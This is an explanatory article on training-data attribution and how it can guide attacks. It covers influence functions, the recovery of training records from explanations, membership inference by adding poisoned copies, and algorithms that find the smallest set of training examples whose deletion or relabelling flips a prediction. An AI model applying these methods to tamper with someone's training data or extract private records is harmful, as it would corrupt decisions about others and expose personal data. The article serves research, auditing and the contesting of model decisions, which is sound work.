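# Training-data attribution as an attack surface: how knowing which examples drove a prediction can help someone change it

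## How training-data attribution works

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example affected a given output of a machine-learning model. A model learns its behaviour from these examples, so one way to explain an output is to identify the examples that pushed the model towards it. Developers use the results to find mislabelled data and diagnose errors, and some researchers want to show the results to people affected by a model's decisions. The results can also help someone change those decisions by tampering with the training data.

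Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, built an automated essay grader from 11,678 student essays, labelling roughly the top-scoring tenth "A" and the rest below A. One test essay, about a cyclist's adventures, has a reference label of A, but the grader put it lower. Their method traces the error to a single training essay, a piece about the mood of a memoir that is labelled below A. Removing that essay and retraining the grader changes the cyclist essay's predicted grade to an A. A flip is a change of this kind, in the predicted class of a particular input after retraining.

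Yang and colleagues use this case to illustrate grounds for an appeal, because the student could fairly argue that an essay about a memoir has no bearing on one about a cyclist. They don't discuss attacks. But a list like this, called an attribution explanation when a person gets to see it, is just as useful to a student who deserves the lower grade and wants the higher one, because it shows which training essay led to the lower grade.

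### The leave-one-out question

The question behind all this is a counterfactual one. What would the model have predicted if this one example had been missing from the training set? To make that exact, let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on example $z$. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters after training on everything, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except $z$. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out influence of $z$ on a test input as

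$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

If the difference is positive, the model does worse without $z$, so $z$ was helping. An example is influential if the difference is large in either direction.

Statisticians asked how individual data points affect a fitted model long before neural networks were common, because a single bad point can ruin a regression. There is no limit to how far one point can shift a least-squares line. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook case in which the data lie along the line $y = 2x$, except for one stray point at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. Including that point makes the least-squares line nearly perpendicular to the line that fits the rest.

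Measuring every example's effect directly takes one training run on the full set and another with each example left out. For the essay grader that is 11,679 runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but impractical for a large network. Modern training also shuffles the data and starts from random parameters, so two runs on identical data can give different predictions for the same test input, and this variation can hide the effect of removing one example. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

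### The influence function

The influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a training example would change a model's prediction. It comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made it practical for modern machine learning. The method calculates how the model's parameters would move if the example had slightly more weight, then extrapolates to the effect of removing it.

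Training picks the parameters that minimise the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, and at the minimum the slope is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Now put a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$. Training would minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead, and its minimum sits at a slightly different place, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

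Next comes a single Newton step. Newton's method treats the loss surface around the current point as a bowl and jumps to the bottom of it. The shape of the bowl comes from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Close to $\hat\theta$, the slope of $R$ is roughly $H$ times the distance moved, which turns the condition above into $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$. Solving for the movement per unit of extra weight gives

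$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

That is the effect on the parameters. The chain rule carries it through to the loss on a test input:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Reading from the right, the training gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how hard the example pulls on the parameters and in which direction. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into actual movement, given how strongly the rest of the data resists. The test gradient $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ measures whether movement in that direction matters for the test input in question. A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ raises the test loss, so $z$ is harmful to that prediction, and a negative score means that $z$ helps, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025),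 in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, spell out. (Hammoudeh and Lowd use the opposite sign, which is a trap for anyone comparing papers.)

Deleting $z$ amounts to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so multiplying the score by $-1/n$ gives the predicted change in test loss. For example, suppose a model is a single number fitted by squared error to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, which gives their mean, 10. The formula predicts that deleting the 30 will change the model by $(10-30)/5 = -4$, to 6, while the true mean of the other four is 5. The predicted change has the right sign but is only $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, a difference that hardly matters when $n$ is in the thousands.

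The same method covers any change to the training set. Adding an example means giving a new example a weight of $+1/n$. Relabelling or altering an example is equivalent to removing the old version and adding the new one, so its effect is the sum of those two effects. Koh and Liang note that this works in theory even for discrete changes, such as a different label or word, though they did not test attacks of that sort. The score can also measure effects on quantities other than the loss. Yang and colleagues replace the test-loss gradient with the gradient of the predicted probability because they care about whether a grade crosses a threshold.

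A neural network's Hessian is far too large to write down, let alone invert, because a model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid this by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ directly, after which each training example requires one gradient and one dot product. The product depends on the test input but not on which training example is being examined, so someone who cares about a single prediction can compute it once and use it to rank the whole training set.

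### Which examples score high

Koh and Liang write out the formula for logistic regression, the simple classifier that Yang and colleagues also used. One factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. If the model gives the right label a 99% probability, that factor is 0.01. If it gives the right label only 10%, the factor is 0.9, and the example has ninety times the influence, other things equal. So examples with high loss, including mislabelled ones and unusual cases that the model never learned to fit, tend to rank highest. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that gradient-based estimates favour high-loss examples so heavily that test inputs from the same class can get nearly identical rankings, which explain little about any one prediction.

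An example's influence also depends on how many others constrain the same direction in parameter space. A single example can move the model a long way in a direction that few others constrain, but where many do, moving that way raises the loss on all of them, which limits the change. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with hospital records. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, after removing 20 children from the data so that only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set. For one of these, chosen at random, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, because almost nothing else in the data affected how the model used the fact that a patient was a child.

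Searching for the training examples most similar to a test input would miss much of what influence functions detect. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the influence formula, and every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. When they restored it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as quite different from the test image.

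Koh and Liang checked their estimates against real retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, they took the 500 examples with the largest scores, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network, an image-recognition model with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the top 100 examples. That is a good result, but the test was easier because they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh.

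The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Deep networks usually have not reached one, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Researchers commonly replace it with a better-behaved matrix, the Gauss–Newton approximation, and add a small constant to the diagonal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, judge that the original formula performs poorly in practice for such reasons, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of real data changes in large language models. The estimates are much more reliable for simple classifiers.

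### Other ways to attribute an output

Retraining-based methods train many models on different subsets of the data and compare the resulting models. Datamodels, for example, fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output on one test input based on which examples were in its training set. Each coefficient measures one example's influence. These methods are the most faithful but require the most computation. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them as typically requiring tens of thousands of retrainings.

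Training-trajectory methods use copies of the model saved during training. The best known, TracIn, multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the test input at each saved copy and sums the results. The sum approximates how much that example's updates lowered the test loss over training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) calls these methods the research frontier but notes that nobody had yet analysed their errors systematically.

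Similarity search ranks training examples by how close they are to the input or output in some representation, often the model's own. Exact text matching looks for passages of the output that appear word for word in the training data. OLMoTrace does this across trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words).

Only some of these methods measure causal effect. Retraining measures it directly, and influence functions estimate it. TracIn partly tracks cause and effect because it follows one actual training run, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it does not estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without an example. An example can get credit for something the model would have learned from the others anyway.

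Similarity search and text matching measure only resemblance. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) supplies the usual terms: "contributive" attribution concerns what the training data did to the model, and "corroborative" attribution concerns which documents agree with the output. A different model that produced the same sentence would have the same corroborative sources, but not necessarily the same contributive ones. The retrieval feature in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) lists training data that the model represents similarly to its output, and the paper expressly does not claim that the listed data influenced the model.

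*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a training text's similarity to an output doesn't prove the model relied on it, and that a text with real causal influence may look unrelated to the output. Barez and colleagues give an example of such influence in which a model has to translate a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text is a bilingual passage about a pop singer's career, which pairs English sentences with Chinese ones but has nothing to do with dogs. In the experiments of *TRAK* (2023), a paper that introduced a faster attribution method, ranking training examples by similarity in the model's representation often produced lists that looked convincing but failed to predict how the model would behave after the data changed. Such similarity is therefore an unreliable guide for someone planning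 a data edit.

### From attribution to data poisoning

Data poisoning is editing training data to change a model's behaviour against the interests of its owner or users. Some poisoners want the model to do badly in general. Others want a particular result on one input, and attribution is most obviously useful to them because it also starts from one input and works back to the data. The edit itself may look innocent. Deleting the memoir essay could be a fair correction or a fraud, depending on who asks for it and why.

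A poisoning attack changes the model by altering its training data, while the better-known attacks on test inputs, often called adversarial examples, change the input and leave the model alone. For instance, an attacker might adjust the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Similarly, the student could reword the cyclist essay until the grader gave it a high score. In a poisoning attack, the essay stays the same and the grader changes. Koh and Liang, who used influence functions for poisoning, describe their altered training images as the training-set counterpart of adversarial test images. Poisoning can also affect everyone else's essays, because they go through the same altered grader.

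An attack guided by attribution first requires knowing which training examples, if edited, would change the chosen prediction. Someone who has the model's parameters and training data, as the owner does, can use the influence formula to find them. An outsider has neither by default and must identify the examples from an explanation or in some other way.

The attacker also needs write access, the ability to change data that a model will be trained on. The student who knows that the memoir essay is to blame can't act on that without a way to get it deleted, relabelled or outweighed by new essays. An attacker may have this knowledge without write access, or write access without the knowledge. Someone who can add essays may also be unable to change the existing ones, and then a list of influential examples is only indirectly useful.

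The last requirement is retraining, because editing the data doesn't change a model that has already been trained. The attacker has to wait for the owner to train it again, and can't control the random starting point or the order of the data. An example that strongly influenced the current model may therefore have less influence on the next one. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a poisoner therefore wants examples whose influence is high on average across possible training runs.

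## What an attribution explanation tells an attacker

An attribution explanation may be an outsider's only clue to which training examples matter. How useful it is depends on what it contains.

Suppose the school gives the student with the cyclist essay the most complete kind of explanation, with the full text of each influential training essay, its label and a signed score. The student can see that the memoir essay pushed the grade down, and by roughly how much. An essay whose score had the opposite sign would be worth copying instead of deleting. Adding up the scores also gives a rough idea of how many essays would have to be deleted before the grade changed.

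The school might show the essays without their influence scores. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies this kind of explanation, based on Koh and Liang's method. The explanation lists the training examples with the largest absolute influence, with or without their scores. Such a list mixes essays that raised the grade with essays that lowered it. The labels help the student guess which essays lowered the grade, since an essay labelled below A will often pull similar essays below A. But the guess can be wrong, as it would have been for many of the 7s in Koh and Liang's digit test.

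Exact text matches and totals by source would give the student much less, because they show only what is in the training data, not what influenced the grade. Matches would show which phrases of the cyclist essay also occur in training essays, but they could miss the memoir essay, which might share no phrases with it. Totals, such as the number of training essays from each exam board, would not identify any essay.

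### Text matches and lists of websites

OLMoTrace, the text-matching tool that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers for its open OLMo language models, searches all of their training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches between the response and the training data, about one for every twenty tokens of the response (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and sorts them by how well they fit the topic of the conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds in total. The user sees a snippet of each document and, for most web pages, can find the original address. For instance, a model's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair leads to web pages with the same wording.

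Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents OLMoTrace returns as causes of the output. They suggest that documents that share wording with an output are likely to have influenced it, but they did not test this. They tested whether the documents were relevant to the topic, and a language model acting as judge rated 63% of the top-ranked ones relevant. So an attacker can learn from OLMoTrace that a page was in the training data and where to find it, but not whether changing the page would change the output.

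Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other identifiers. Each new name interrupted the match, splitting longer passages into short fragments that many documents shared. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

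Disclosure laws require even less detail. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. For scraped data, providers must list the top 10% of website domains by amount of content, though small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000. Providers don't have to list individual works or disclose the exact mix of sources, and they give the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, only within one of three broad ranges. The Commission also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

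Providers were slow to publish. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but enforcement started only a year later, and models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary available by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. The law firm Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) describes the requirement as a high-level summary with 12 disclosures, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the number of data points. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* adds that the law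 covers systems released since January 2022 and has no explicit exemption for trade secrets. xAI has challenged the law, partly on trade-secret grounds. But *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a wiki article, cites legal commentators who think compliance by OpenAI and Anthropic weakens xAI's argument, because it suggests that companies can satisfy the law without revealing sensitive details.

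OLMoTrace and both laws therefore reveal what was in the training data, but not how much it influenced a prediction. Knowing what was in the data may still help an attacker decide where to plant data, since a company that scraped a site heavily once may well scrape it again. It doesn't help much in choosing which record to change.

### Recovering training records from explanations

An explanation that shows influential examples also reveals training data, a few records at a time. Shokri and colleagues measured how much of a dataset someone could collect this way. They used US census records, photographs of dogs and fish, and the diabetic patients' hospital records that Koh and Liang had used. Each training set held 2,000 examples, or 1,800 for the photographs, which was small enough to measure influence exactly by retraining without each example in turn. The models were logistic regressions,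 and for the photographs their inputs came from a pretrained image network. Each query to the model returned the one, five or ten most influential training examples.

Their simplest attack was membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker submits the record and checks whether it appears among the examples given to explain its own prediction. With five examples per explanation, this exposed 63% of the hospital training records, 24% of the photographs and 21% of the census records. The attack produces no false alarms, because the explanation displays the training record itself. On the same hospital and census data, attacks using explanations that show which input features mattered did no better than guessing, though those attacks were against neural networks.

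Unusual records were often more exposed. Bird photographs made up 0.6% of the dog and fish images, and 64% of them appeared as their own top explanation, compared with 16% of all images. Every hospital patient under ten was exposed when explanations showed five examples, though this group was only 0.2% of the 2,000 records, or about four patients. The result fits Koh and Liang's finding that a few children had enormous influence on predictions for other children. Young people in the census data were unusually safe, with at most 1% exposed. Hardly any of them were in the high-income group, so the model could predict their income from age without relying on any one record.

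Shokri and colleagues then tried to reconstruct whole training sets, starting with no records. Random queries soon stopped revealing new records because the same few unusual examples kept appearing in the explanations. In the photograph data, the most prominent image was typically among the top five examples for 1,069 of the 1,800 training images. After 1,000 random queries that returned ten examples each, an attacker had less than 2% of the set.

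The way round this is to ask about inputs on which the records already found have no influence. A logistic regression's prediction for an input $y$ depends on $w^{\top}y + b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Retraining without the record $x$ gives slightly different values, $w_{-x}$ and $b_{-x}$. The record has no influence on $y$ wherever the two models agree:

$$w^{\top}y + b = w_{-x}^{\top}y + b_{-x}.$$

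With $n$ features, this is a single linear equation in $n$ unknowns, so its solutions form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The attacker queries inputs that reveal $x$ until the influence scores determine the surface, then queries only inputs on it. The record $x$ has no influence there, so a different record must rank first. Each recovered record removes one dimension from the search space, so the method can find roughly as many records as the data has features.

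On the photographs, with 2,048 features, the method recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training examples, or 99.4%. On the census and hospital records, with just over 100 features each, it recovered only 4 to 5%. Even the result on the photographs would be hard to repeat against a real service. Shokri and colleagues used $n$ queries for each recovered record, or about 3.7 million for the photographs. The queries are also points in the image network's feature space, so an attacker would have to find actual images that produce them.

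This method needs the influence scores, but a simpler one needs only the examples. The attacker submits each revealed record as a new query and collects the records that come back. This usually recovers slightly more records than the largest group that all lead to one another, which averaged 50 photographs, 167 census records and 228 hospital records. That is a tiny share of the photographs, but well over what the first method found in the other two datasets. Withholding the scores would therefore have protected most of the photographs but done little for the census or hospital records.

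None of these attacks changes a prediction, but recovering the training set removes one of an outsider's main handicaps. The attacker can use the records to train a surrogate, a model to study in place of the real target, and then estimate how much each record influenced any prediction, including those the service never explained.

### Adding data in order to read it

Write access can also reveal what is in the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who adds examples to a training set once and can then only query the finished model. To find out whether a target record was already in the data, the attacker adds examples that would make that record unusually influential.

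The clearest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the $k$ closest training examples, where $k$ is odd. An attacker can use its prediction for a target example to determine with certainty whether that example was in the training data. The attacker first adds $k-1$ copies of the target, half with the right label and half with a wrong one, plus a slightly altered copy that also has the wrong label. If the target was already in the data, there are now $k$ exact copies, and the original breaks the tie in favour of the right label. If it wasn't, the altered copy gets the last vote and the classifier predicts the wrong label.

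Neural networks don't break ties this neatly, so the attacker adds several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is in the training set, it then becomes a high-loss outlier with a large influence on the model. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised the share of training images that the attack correctly identified from 7% to 59%.

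Without the added copies, the model was at least 99.98% confident in the right label for one photograph of a ship, whether or not the photograph was in the training data, so an attacker could learn almost nothing from its confidence. With 16 mislabelled copies, its confidence in the right label ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% when the original was in the data and never rose above 2.4% when it wasn't. For the images that had been hardest to identify as training data, four mislabelled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%.

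The approach also works on text. Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit secret in a language model's training text, and adding 64 sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find the secret from 9,018 to 230.

Adding data can also reduce the computing power an attacker needs. This attack usually compares the target model with other models that the attacker trains on similar data, and Tramèr and colleagues used more than a hundred of these. When they added 16 mislabelled copies of each target example to the training data, a simple cut-off on the target model's confidence worked nearly as well without the extra models.

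An attacker who can write to a small part of the training data might therefore use one round of training to learn about the data and the next to change a prediction. Tramèr and colleagues did not try the second step. In the first, the attacker must already have the target record or something very like it, so the attack can confirm a guess about what is in the data but can't identify which examples drove a given prediction.

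### What an attacker could work out alone

If an attacker already has an open model and similar data, publishing attributions may add little, because the attacker can compute them. That is the main objection to treating explanations as a danger. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or extract private data, and they argue that the right comparison is with the same attacker minus the explanation:

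$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

Here $M$ measures how well attack $A$ succeeds, $o$ is the model's ordinary output, $e$ is the explanation, $K$ is what the attacker already knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries allowed. The difference is how much the explanation itself adds to the attack's success.

Explanations can add little to what an attacker learns from predictions. In one of the cleaner comparisons in the review, an attacker trained a copy of an image classifier, either on its predictions alone or on its predictions and explanations. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Some attackers made their own explanations when the service released none, and still gained part of the advantage. But these explanations highlight parts of the input, not influential training examples.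 The only attack in the review that used influence scores relied on access to the model and its training that outsiders don't normally have.

An official attribution is most likely to add something when the training data is private. A student could train a surrogate grader on similar essays and learn what kinds of essay lower grades, but the surrogate couldn't identify the memoir essay unless it was in the student's data. Anyone who wants a record deleted or relabelled has to know which record it is. An attacker who adds new examples designs them instead of finding them, so similar data may be nearly as good for that purpose.

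An official explanation is also more valuable to an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture, because a surrogate model with a different design may rank the same examples differently. How well data edits transfer between architectures is an empirical question, and some of the relevant experiments involve language models.

Attribution can also require a lot of computation. Shokri and colleagues cut their hospital and census training sets to 2,000 records so that one experiment would finish within a few hours, and Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. An owner who runs such a calculation and publishes the result is giving it to people who lacked the resources to run it themselves.

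If a model is small and both it and its training data are public, an official attribution gives an attacker little beyond convenience. The same is true of OLMoTrace, although the OLMo models are not small. Ai2 already publishes their training data, so the tool exposes no new records and only saves an attacker from building a 40-terabyte search index.

None of these experiments measures how much an explanation adds to a poisoning attack. Oksuz and colleagues left poisoning out of their review, Shokri and colleagues stopped once they had recovered the records, and Tramèr and colleagues gave their attacker no explanations. A test on a small classifier would be fairly simple. Two attackers would get the same set of data resembling the training data and the same number of edits, but only one would see the explanations. The researchers would retrain the model after each attack and count the changed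 predictions. Without such a result, the case for restricting explanations to prevent poisoning lacks the direct measurements that support the privacy case.

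## The smallest set of training examples that reverses a decision

Deleting one training essay was enough to raise the cyclist essay's grade. Most predictions depend on more than one example, so reversing a prediction usually requires finding a set of examples. A smaller set leaves a student with fewer essays to argue about in an appeal, and an attacker with fewer records to tamper with. Trying every set is infeasible because each test takes a training run, and the essay data contain about 68 million pairs and more than $10^{34}$ sets of ten.

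### Adding up influence until the prediction crosses

Yang and colleagues avoid nearly all of the retraining by using influence functions to predict what each deletion would do. Their method is for two-class problems in which the model outputs a probability and predicts the positive class if that probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. It starts by estimating how much deleting each training example $z_i$ would change the probability $f(x_t)$ for the test input:

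$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence formula for deletion, applied to the probability instead of the test loss.

The method then sorts the examples by how far deleting each one should move the probability towards the threshold, largest first. It works down the list, adding each estimated change to the current probability until the total crosses the threshold, and proposes deleting the examples counted so far. Suppose the grader gives an essay a 40% chance of an A, and deleting the top three training essays should add 6, 3 and 2 percentage points. The running total goes to 46%, 49% and 51%, so the method proposes deleting all three. If the total never crosses the threshold, the method proposes nothing.

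Retraining the model without the proposed examples is the only way to confirm that removing them reverses the prediction. Proposing a set takes only arithmetic on a single trained model, which is fast. For a dataset of movie reviews, one pass for all 872 test inputs took five seconds or less.

All the estimates are calculated from the model trained on the full data, so they become less accurate as the set of removed examples grows. An iterative version of the method tries to correct for this. It shifts the parameters by the change predicted for removing the first set, which approximates a model trained without those examples. It then recalculates the influence of each example in the set using the shifted parameters, and looks for a smaller subset whose removal would still move the prediction across the threshold. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average.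 With word counts as features, the average set fell from 352 examples to 134 for the essays and from 345 to 177 for a collection of tweets. The iterative version can only shrink the first set, so it doesn't help when the first pass finds none.

### How often deletion worked

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on movie reviews, essays, tweets, short texts expressing joy or sadness, and forum posts that might be hate speech. Every model was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which guarantees a single best set of parameters. The features were either word counts or the numerical representation that BERT, a neural language model, produced for each text.

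When they deleted the sets proposed by the iterative version and retrained, between 8% and 91% of test predictions flipped, depending on the dataset and features. The two highest results, both 91%, came from the tweets and the joy-or-sadness texts with word counts. The essays were lowest, at 11% with word counts and 8% with BERT features, mainly because the method proposed a set for only 12% and 9% of the test essays. Most of the proposed sets did flip the prediction after retraining. The method may have proposed so few because nine in ten training essays have labels below A, so that for most test essays even the estimated effects of all the helpful deletions combined did not reach the threshold. The cyclist essay was therefore unusual, and most students at the imaginary school could not use this method to get a better grade.

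When the method did propose a set, retraining usually confirmed the flip, in about 90% or more of cases with word counts and 76% to 91% with BERT features. The sets averaged between 1.0% and 4.4% of the training data, though for many inputs a few dozen examples were enough. The larger sets from the first version worked slightly more often, flipping 98% of the tweet predictions with word counts, compared with 91% for the trimmed sets. Both versions stop as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, so a small error in the estimate can prevent the flip, and trimming the set leaves less room for error.

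Yang and colleagues found that less confident predictions tended to need fewer deletions to reverse, but that deleting a small set of training examples could also reverse many predictions made with moderate or high confidence.

In one case, deleting a single training example would have reversed the model's classification of a movie review. The test review praised a film for turning a "sex drugs and show tunes" plot into something richer, but the model classified it as negative. The iterative method traced this to one negative training review, which complained of an overstylised mixture of sex, psychology, drugs and philosophy. The two reviews share little beyond some vocabulary, so a person contesting the result would have a reasonable argument.

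### The same method in economics

Economists had already used almost the same method to check whether published findings depend on a handful of observations. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate an influence score for each observation, sort the scores, add up the largest and rerun the analysis without the observations that have those scores. Yang and colleagues developed their method independently and learned of the earlier work during peer review.

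One of the economic examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to credit reduced a household's business profit by \$4.55 a fortnight, with a standard error of \$5.88, so the effect was not statistically significant. One household had a score of 4.95, so removing it was expected to turn the estimate positive, and the estimate did rise to \$0.40. Removing 15 households raised it to \$7.03 with a standard error of \$2.55, which is a significant effect in the opposite direction. Other findings that Broderick and colleagues examined held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

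They also worked out what makes a result fragile. Let $\Delta$ be the distance the result has to move and $\hat\sigma$ a measure of how widely the influence scores spread. By the linear estimate, removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can overturn the result only if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma} \le \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 1% of the data, the right-hand side is about 0.1. The condition is necessary, but the exact limit may be lower, depending on the distribution of the scores. The condition doesn't depend on the number of observations, so more data of the same kind increases the number of records that someone has to remove, but generally not their share of the data. The argument applies to any smooth function of the fitted parameters, including a predicted probability.

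### Relabelling instead of deleting

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) looks for the smallest set of training examples whose relabeling would flip a prediction. It uses the same sorting and adding as the deletion paper, which has the same first author, but estimates the effect of switching an example's label instead of deleting the example. The search takes at most 300 milliseconds per test input on a laptop processor.

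Switching a label should do more than deleting the example, and for logistic regression the formula shows by how much. Suppose an example has features $x$ and label 1, and the model gives that label a probability of $p$. The gradient of its loss is $(p-1)x$, so deleting it changes the parameters by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}(1-p)\,H^{-1}x,$$

while switching its label to 0 changes them by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}x.$$

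Switching an example's label moves the model in the same direction as deleting the example, but the change is larger by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the correct label. If $p$ is 90%, switching the label has ten times the effect of deletion. Deleting an example that the model fits well does little because the rest of the data already supports the same prediction, but giving it the wrong label makes it evidence against that prediction.

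The next table shows the percentage of test inputs for which each method proposed a set, and the percentage for which retraining confirmed the flip. The deletion results are for the iterative version.

| Data and features | Deletion: set proposed | Deletion: flip confirmed | Relabelling: set proposed | Relabelling: flip confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 78 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
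| Movie reviews, BERT | 79 | 72 | 100 | 73 |
| Essays, word counts | 12 | 11 | 77 | 40 |
| Essays, BERT | 9 | 8 | 76 | 39 |
| Hate speech, word counts | 67 | 60 | 99 | 87 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53 | 44 | 99 | 86 |
| Tweets, word counts | 99 | 91 | 100 | 75 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90 | 68 | 100 | 68 |

Relabelling also flipped 49% of predictions on a dataset of consumer loans, so its confirmed flips range from 39% to 87%. On the essays, it flipped about four in ten grades, while deletion flipped about one in ten. But its proposals were less reliable than deletion's. Retraining confirmed only about half of them for the essays and 87% for hate speech, the highest rate. One likely reason is that switching a label changes the model more than deleting an example does, and influence estimates are only accurate for small changes.

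In the relabelling paper's results, between 13% and 61% of predictions did not flip, and the method returned no set of labels to switch for 39% of the loan inputs. These results don't support the abstract's claim that switching fewer than 2% of the training labels can "always" flip a prediction. A heading in the body says "usually", which is more accurate but still too strong for the essays and loans.

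The evidence that relabelling needs fewer edits is better. On data without added errors, the average set for relabelling was 67 examples for the loans, 138.5 for the movie reviews and 49.3 for hate speech. The iterative deletion method needed 440.4, 636.8 and 411.6 respectively, or roughly five to eight times as many. (The average for the movie reviews is itself slightly over 2% of the 6,920 training reviews, so at least some of those sets must have been larger than the abstract allows.)

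The movie-review comparison is less reliable than the other two. For the same collection of reviews, the earlier paper reported average deletion sets of 151 examples with word counts and 303 with BERT features, while the later paper reported 636.8. The later average covers a random subset of test inputs, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is big enough that I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

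### Fixing errors or creating them

A smallest set can consist of mistakes, though it need not. In one demonstration, Yang, Xu and Yu deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 hate-speech training posts. The resulting model wrongly flagged a harmless comment about the people who pay someone's wages. Their method traced the error to a single training post, the word "Worker", which they had mislabelled as hate speech. Correcting that label would have fixed the prediction.

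A further experiment switched 30% of the training labels and looked for sets of examples whose relabelling would reverse the model's mistakes. For the loans, the average set contained 11.6 examples with wrong labels and 22.9 with right ones. About a third of the set was therefore mislabelled, hardly more than the 30% expected from picking at random. The share was 38% for the movie reviews and 87% for hate speech. A borrower could use such a set to get a wrong decision reversed, but most of the changes would make other people's correct labels wrong.

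For the loans, deletion found a higher proportion of mislabelled examples (63%) than relabelling did, which is consistent with influence functions tending to rank such examples highly. The estimate for relabelling lacks the factor that causes this tendency, so it does not favour mislabelled examples. Relabelling changes a prediction with fewer examples than deletion, but it may be less useful for finding problems in the data.

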